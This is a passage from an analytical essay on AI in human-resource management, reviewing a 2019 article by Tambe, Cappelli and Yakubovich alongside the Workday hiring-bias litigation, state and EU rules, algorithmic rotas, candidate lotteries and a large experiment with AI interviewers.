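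The case has been difficult to prove. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group bringing the age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the wider class action that the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It says that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data obtained for the case contain no ages. It also says that recruiters at each employer make the decisions, and that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

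These are Workday's arguments, not findings. Comparing rejection stories reveals little, since most applicants are rejected with or without an algorithm. The court would need selection rates by age. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. She has yet to decide whether the applicants can sue as a group, whether Workday was the employers' agent and whether its software discriminated against anyone.

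The article is right that an algorithm's bias is easier to prove, but only for someone who has the scores, the outcomes and the applicants' race, sex or age. Bommasani and colleagues could do their analysis because pymetrics gave them the data. Most rejected applicants don't know that software scored them, which experts give as one reason there have been few lawsuits so far.

### The rules in December 2026

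No US federal statute specifically covers hiring algorithms, so the general discrimination laws apply. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Executive Order 14281). Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main law on employment discrimination.

States and cities have added their own requirements:

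| Place | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| New York City | Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit and notice to candidates. |
| California | Regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep the records for four years. |
| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers must tell people when they use AI in hiring and may not use it in a way that has a discriminatory effect. |
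| Connecticut | Since October 2026, employers can't use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. |

New York's law is the oldest of these and has the best-known weaknesses. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day and a December 2025 state audit that criticized the city's enforcement. Employers also have some discretion over whether the law covers them. The law's official example of an audit appears to merge data from different positions and employers, and merging data this way made pymetrics' results look acceptable. Bommasani and colleagues recommend auditing each position separately. California's record-keeping rule may be more useful to applicants, because much of the Workday case depends on missing data.

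The European Union's AI Act regulates the system before anyone complains. It classes software as high-risk if it is used to filter applications, evaluate candidates, monitor staff, or make decisions about promotion or dismissal. Vendors must manage the risks, document the system and make human oversight possible, and employers who use it have their own duties. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. An employer should therefore check the current text of the Act before planning around either date.

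### Would causal models be fairer?

Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich also object to judging people by group probabilities instead of their own conduct. Suppose the insurer's model gives a woman a lower score because people with long commutes like hers often quit early, though she has never left a job in under five years. The prediction may be right on average, but it penalizes her for what other people did.

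Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich think that causal models are fairer and easier to defend, because the employer can say why each factor matters. This is partly true, since an employer that can explain why the work requires a skill will probably testify more convincingly than one relying on a model with a thousand unexplained weights.

The distinction between groups and individuals is less sharp than it sounds, though. A typing test measures an applicant's own typing, but the insurer still relies on how other fast typists performed. A causal model also relies on other people's records, but it uses fewer factors and may give the applicant a reason she can understand.

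Using a factor in a model can be unfair even when it does cause the outcome. Long commutes may wear people out, but if housing in the city is segregated by race, a model that counts commuting time may have adverse impact. Similarly, if some customers refused to buy from women, being a woman would reduce an agent's sales, and a causal model of sales could correctly include sex. The law forbids employers to hire on that basis, and most people would agree with the law.

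In court, the employer has to show that its procedure is related to the job, and a good correlation with performance can do that without a causal explanation. Causal knowledge may help the plaintiff. If the insurer's experiment showed that working from home two days a week kept handlers who lived far away from leaving, a rejected applicant could cite home working as a less discriminatory alternative.

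### Drawing lots between close candidates

Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich would choose at random between candidates with nearly equal scores. A small difference in scores is weak evidence of who will perform better. If a test has a validity of 0.30 and two candidates' scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the higher scorer has about a 51% chance of being the better performer, assuming scores and performance follow a bell curve. A lottery between them would therefore barely reduce the expected performance of the person hired, and neither candidate could complain that the other was chosen through favoritism.

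A lottery can also reduce adverse impact. If 50 men and 50 women apply for 10 jobs and the top 10 scorers are eight men and two women, hiring by score gives an impact ratio of 0.25. If the top 20 scorers, 11 men and nine women, have scores too close to separate, a lottery among them will choose 4.5 women on average, which raises the ratio to 0.82. About one draw in five would still choose three women or fewer.

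The improvement depends on who is in the top 20. If a biased score has put 18 men there, the lottery will mostly choose men, and the losers will have good reason to doubt that it was fair. The insurer also has to decide how close candidates' scores must be to qualify for the lottery. That cut-off is part of the selection procedure, so the insurer may have to defend it in court like any other part.

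Lotteries would also reduce the repeated rejections in the pymetrics data. An applicant who falls just below one fixed cut-off will tend to fall below similar ones elsewhere, whereas separate lotteries would give her a new chance each time. They would not help someone whose score is far too low everywhere, and for that person it matters much more whether the score predicts anything.

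## Employee reactions, participation and the article's influence

The article's fourth challenge is that employees may object to decisions made by software, even accurate and lawful ones. Cappelli gave Knowledge at Wharton the example of a weekend rota. Suppose the insurer's scheduling software gives a handler two Saturdays in a row. Complaining to her supervisor won't help, because the supervisor didn't draw up the rota and can't change it. In the past, the supervisor could have admitted this was unfair and promised to make up for it the following week. The handler would still have worked the second Saturday, but her supervisor would have owed her a favour.

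Software can produce such a rota even when it works correctly. If the insurer needs two of a team of ten every Saturday and the software draws names afresh each week, each handler will work two Saturdays in a row about twice a year. A rule against consecutive Saturdays would prevent this, and the software could also count everyone's bad shifts and even them out. But no rule will cover every wedding and sick child, so someone nearby still needs authority to change the rota.

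Cappelli thinks employees' relationship with their supervisor is central to how they feel about their employer, and that companies haven't considered what will happen if software weakens it. Employees may cooperate less. TUM School of Management (2024) reports research in which employees managed by algorithms were less likely to help others than colleagues with human managers. The insurer might not notice such a change, because its records don't show which employees teach newcomers.

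Supervisors' discretion also harms some employees, since a supervisor who can promise one person a better week can give all the good weeks to her friends. Nyberg, Schleicher and colleagues (2025), in *A Brave New World of Human Resources Research*, cite an OECD survey in which 43% of employees said AI had made management fairer and 9% said it had made management less fair. The survey covered opinions about AI in general, not just its use in rotas, but it gives little support to the idea that most employees resent being managed with AI.

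Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich also draw a parallel with scientific management, Frederick Taylor's movement of the early twentieth century. Engineters timed each step of a job, worked out the most efficient method and told workers to follow it. The workers had little say, and many resisted. The parallel is closest in warehouses. Berg and Johnston describe how software there directs workers to each item, records their speed and helps managers set targets. They also describe a system for slaughterhouses that used wearable sensors to classify workers' movements as productive or unproductive. Its programmers had not allowed for unexpected problems on the line, so someone waiting for the line to restart could look idle.

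Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich point out that bad news is sometimes easier to accept from a machine. A handler who learns from career software that she is unlikely to become a team leader needn't wonder whether her manager dislikes her. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that employees may resist automation less in performance appraisal, because they have never much liked how managers do it. But Tambe told Knowledge at Wharton that even if an algorithm makes a medical decision, you probably don't want a machine to deliver it to the patient. A machine probably helps most when people would suspect a human messenger of bias, and least when they need sympathy or want to argue.

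### Explaining a score of 86

Cappelli asks how an employer would explain to someone that she missed a promotion because the algorithm gave her 86 and a colleague 92. If the model is a simple weighted sum, the employer can at least break down the six-point gap, for example into one point from experience, two from a test and three from commuting distance. For more complicated models, Charlwood and Guenole (2022), in *Can HR adapt to the paradoxes of artificial intelligence?*, point to techniques such as SHAP values, which similarly divide a prediction among its inputs.

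This may not satisfy her, because half the gap comes from her commute and she will want to know why living far away would make her a worse team leader. The breakdown shows only that the model counted her commute. An employer that had followed the article's advice on causal reasoning would have needed to explain why commuting distance mattered before including it in the model.

A gap of six points may be weak evidence of who would do better, as with close candidates for a job. An honest employer would tell her so, though that would make the decision harder to defend.

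Even a complete explanation can leave an employee angry. Cappelli imagines telling someone that she must work three Saturdays in a row because she happens to fit the work needs. She would understand how the rota was made but still think it unfair.

### When people know what counts

Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich warn that people change their answers and social media posts once they know an employer is scoring them. A model trained on posts people wrote for their friends may therefore predict badly when people start writing for recruiters.

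Some hiring systems are very easy to game. Berg and Johnston studied the patent documents for software that the Treasury Board of Canada tried out in 2024. The software transcribed recorded interviews and looked for words that its designers associated with a "growth mindset", such as "growth", "development" and "learning". Candidates who used these words more often got a higher score, so anyone who had read the patent could have raised their score just by repeating them.

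A typing test is much harder to cheat on, because the obvious way to raise your score is to type faster. If a factor causes good work, people who improve it to get a higher score will also do the job better. This is another argument for causal reasoning, and perhaps a better one than fairness.

Employers often prefer secrecy. Berg and Johnston cite Rahman's research on a freelancing platform that changed its scoring algorithm without notice and didn't explain the new scores, to keep freelancers from gaming them. The freelancers then couldn't tell what they were doing well or how to improve.

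Managers can also game the software. Nyberg and colleagues point out that a language model may give different answers to the same question, so a manager who dislikes a hiring recommendation could reword the prompt until the model produces one they prefer. If the model recommends the manager's candidate in 30% of runs, there is an 83% chance that it will do so at least once in five independent runs. The employer can prevent this by fixing the prompt in advance and recording every run.

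### Giving employees a say

Employee contribution, the article's third principle, is meant to make algorithmic decisions more acceptable. The insurer would have to publish the assumptions behind its rota and let handlers and supervisors help choose the criteria. The handlers might point out that the software counts Saturdays but not late evenings. The insurer would also have to give someone the power to hear appeals, so that anyone given two Saturdays in a row would know whom to ask for a change.

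Tambe pointed out that an employer that starts with low-stakes advice, such as the training suggestions Cappelli recommends, can also learn about its data and staff. But advice based on what similar employees did next could steer women towards the jobs women took in the past. Nyberg and colleagues warn that even a chatbot that explains employment benefits can make mistakes that bind the employer, and they cite a customer's legal case over advice from Air Canada's chatbot.

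The article is clearer about why employees should take part than about how. It doesn't settle whether they could veto a criterion, or who decides if employees want Saturday shifts shared equally and the employer wants the lowest cost. An employer could hold one meeting, ignore what it heard and say that employees had contributed. Charlwood and Guenole note that some European countries already allow algorithmic management tools only if worker representatives agree to them.

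The best example of participation comes from BT, the British telecommunications company. Managers used to assign repair jobs to field technicians. BT then worked with the technicians to build software that let each of them choose from a list of suitable jobs. Berg and Johnston report that productivity rose by 10% and absence for mental health reasons fell by more than a third. They mention no comparison group that got the software without helping to design it, so it is hard to know how much the consultation contributed, and the freedom to choose jobs may have mattered more.

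Managers' contributions can be just as important. Charlwood and Guenole describe a multinational whose developers wanted to build a hiring model from data alone, without help from people who knew the jobs. The company's experts objected that the model might select people on traits that had no effect on their work. According to Berg and Johnston, the first pilot's assessments of who was promising differed from those of hiring managers, so the developers asked the managers to write down their reasons and retrained the model. After two years the company settled on a hybrid of software and human judgment, with a simpler model that people could explain. Many employers would find two years too long, especially when they could buy a vendor's product much sooner.

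Software can also meet its designers' goals when there is little sign that workers helped design it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Massachusetts used an algorithm to match nursing staff with short-staffed care homes, and the number of staff per resident rose. The people behind it credited close collaboration between the homes, policymakers and developers but, as Berg and Johnston observe, didn't mention the nurses. Participation may therefore matter less to whether a system works than to how workers experience it.

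### An experiment with 70,000 applicants

Brian Jabarian of Chicago Booth and Luca Henkel of Erasmus University Rotterdam ran the largest test of how people react to AI in hiring. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* (2026) describes their work with PSG Global Solutions, a recruiting firm. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. People then assessed every applicant's interview and standardized test and decided whom to hire.

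Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. These are relative differences, so for every 100 offers recruiters made after human interviews, they made about 112 after the same number of AI interviews. The AI interviews produced more relevant information and fewer vague answers, which probably helped recruiters recognize suitable people.

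The retention result is weak evidence that AI interviews lead to better matches. If all three percentages are shares of everyone interviewed, people who started work after an AI interview were about as likely to stay as other starters, and more of them remained mainly because more had started. Chicago Booth Review reports that they were 6% more likely to stay, which doesn't fit the other figures. Thirty days is also a short time to judge a match.

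Given the choice, 80% of applicants picked the AI. Jabarian and Henkel suggest that it was convenient and seemed fairer and more standardized. Convenience may explain much of the preference, since the AI was available at any hour, and a choice made for convenience is weak evidence of trust. However, applicants who spoke to the AI reported half as much gender discrimination. Most of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do no better than people, so an employer shouldn't rely on its managers' intuition about what others will accept.

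The experiment tested whether people mind talking to a machine when they apply for a job, and most of these applicants evidently didn't. It didn't test how they would feel about a machine rejecting them, because people made the decisions. The applicants also had no supervisor whose favours they could lose. They could apply elsewhere if they disliked the interviewer, whereas a handler who dislikes her rota has to live with it or resign.

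The article's second principle suggests a better test of the Saturday problem. A large employer could randomly give some teams a software rota, others a rota from their supervisor, and others a software rota that the supervisor may change. It could compare how many people leave and how often colleagues cover for each other. If the third group did as well as the second, the employer could keep the software and still let supervisors exchange favours with their staff.

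### Replies from other researchers

Charlwood and Guenole cite the 2019 article twice, for the difficulty of developing AI for HR and for the principle that people affected by it should help decide how it develops. They disagree with much of the public debate about which danger is greatest, and call bias "eminently solvable". Their reasons are that a psychologist can identify the skills a job requires instead of using the current top performers as the model, and that programmers have several ways to reduce the differences between groups.

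This claim sounds too confident given the results at pymetrics, which tried to remove bias from each model and still had adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions tested. Charlwood and Guenole could reply that adverse impact isn't necessarily bias, because a model may measure everyone equally well and still select groups at different rates. They acknowledge that removing such differences usually makes predictions less accurate. Their claim is therefore stronger for measurement errors than for the choice between accuracy and equal selection rates, which the employer has to make.

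Charlwood and Guenole think AI is more likely to make jobs worse. Firms usually buy technology to cut labour costs, so developers have a reason to build systems that speed up work and reduce workers' control over it. Retailers have used scheduling software to minimize both labour hours and the number of employees who work enough to qualify for better benefits, which left workers with unstable incomes. US discrimination law does little to stop this, since an employer can treat everyone equally badly.

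The 2019 article treats employees' reactions mainly as an obstacle to using AI well, which is a serious gap. People who badly need their jobs may accept a miserable rota without complaint, and the employer would then conclude that the scheduling software works.

Berg and Johnston call the optimism of those who promote AI in HR, such as consulting firms, misplaced. In support, they cite the 2019 article's warning that a model built on other employers' data may not suit a particular company, and they apply it to pay. If software bases its salary recommendations on industry averages, they are useful only to employers whose jobs and workers resemble the average.

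Berg and Johnston's main criticism goes further than the article's first challenge. They argue that the inability to turn a goal such as "the best candidate" into something measurable is a bigger problem in recruitment than poor data. Some employers, for instance, have used a game about inflating a digital balloon to measure applicants' appetite for risk. Data from a wider range of players would be more representative, but wouldn't show that the game is relevant to the job. The article's answer would be to test whether the game predicts performance. That works if the employer has a reasonable measure of performance, and Berg and Johnston doubt that employers often have one for complex work.

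Still, Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich don't reject AI in HR. They recommend that HR staff help design the system, along with workers whose schedules or appraisals it affects. This recommendation is close to employee contribution, and the BT case gives it more practical support than the article could in 2019.

### What the authors have written since

Cappelli returned to the subject with Nikolai Rogovsky in *Artificial intelligence in human resource management* (2023), a working paper for the UN's International Labour Organization. They warn that companies are enthusiastically adopting AI before they fully understand its effects on the workforce. They connect this with the organization's aim of broader employee representation, which gives participation a more political meaning than it has when a company consults employees about its own software.

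All three authors wrote about language models in a 2024 article and then joined 14 other scholars on the paper by Nyberg and colleagues. That paper cites the 2019 article in its opening paragraph, but because the three co-wrote it, it is better evidence of how their views developed than of their influence on others. It grew out of a spring 2024 meeting with 37 heads of HR, mostly from Fortune 500 companies. Six years after the workshop behind the original article, these executives still found assembling their data a formidable task.

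The heads of HR were also worried about trust. One cited research in which a large majority of employees thought AI tools were good, but far fewer trusted their leaders not to abuse the tools. Participants expected more conflict between workers and management, and perhaps more unions in white-collar jobs. The fourth challenge is therefore also about trust in managers, because explaining an algorithm won't reassure employees who understand it but distrust the person using it.

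Nyberg and colleagues recommend that a governing body review proposed uses of AI and consider employees' interests. They list technological, strategic, human, ethical and legal expertise for this body but don't require that ordinary employees sit on it, which makes this a weaker form of participation than BT's. Their call for constant experimentation is also less rigorous than the 2019 article's, since the executives mostly meant trying things quickly and learning from feedback. Without a randomly chosen comparison group, an employer can easily credit a new tool with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

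Cappelli has remained wary of treating people as an optimization problem. In November 2026 he criticized AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for putting technologists in charge of HR. Stoller (2026), in *Why engineers make risky CEOs, according to one Wharton professor*, quotes his advice to warn the general counsel, because "they're going to be busy." He thinks engineers may put cutting staff ahead of developing and supporting them. He doesn't say technologists can't do the job, but he would have them learn to manage people first, perhaps by spending time in an HR team.
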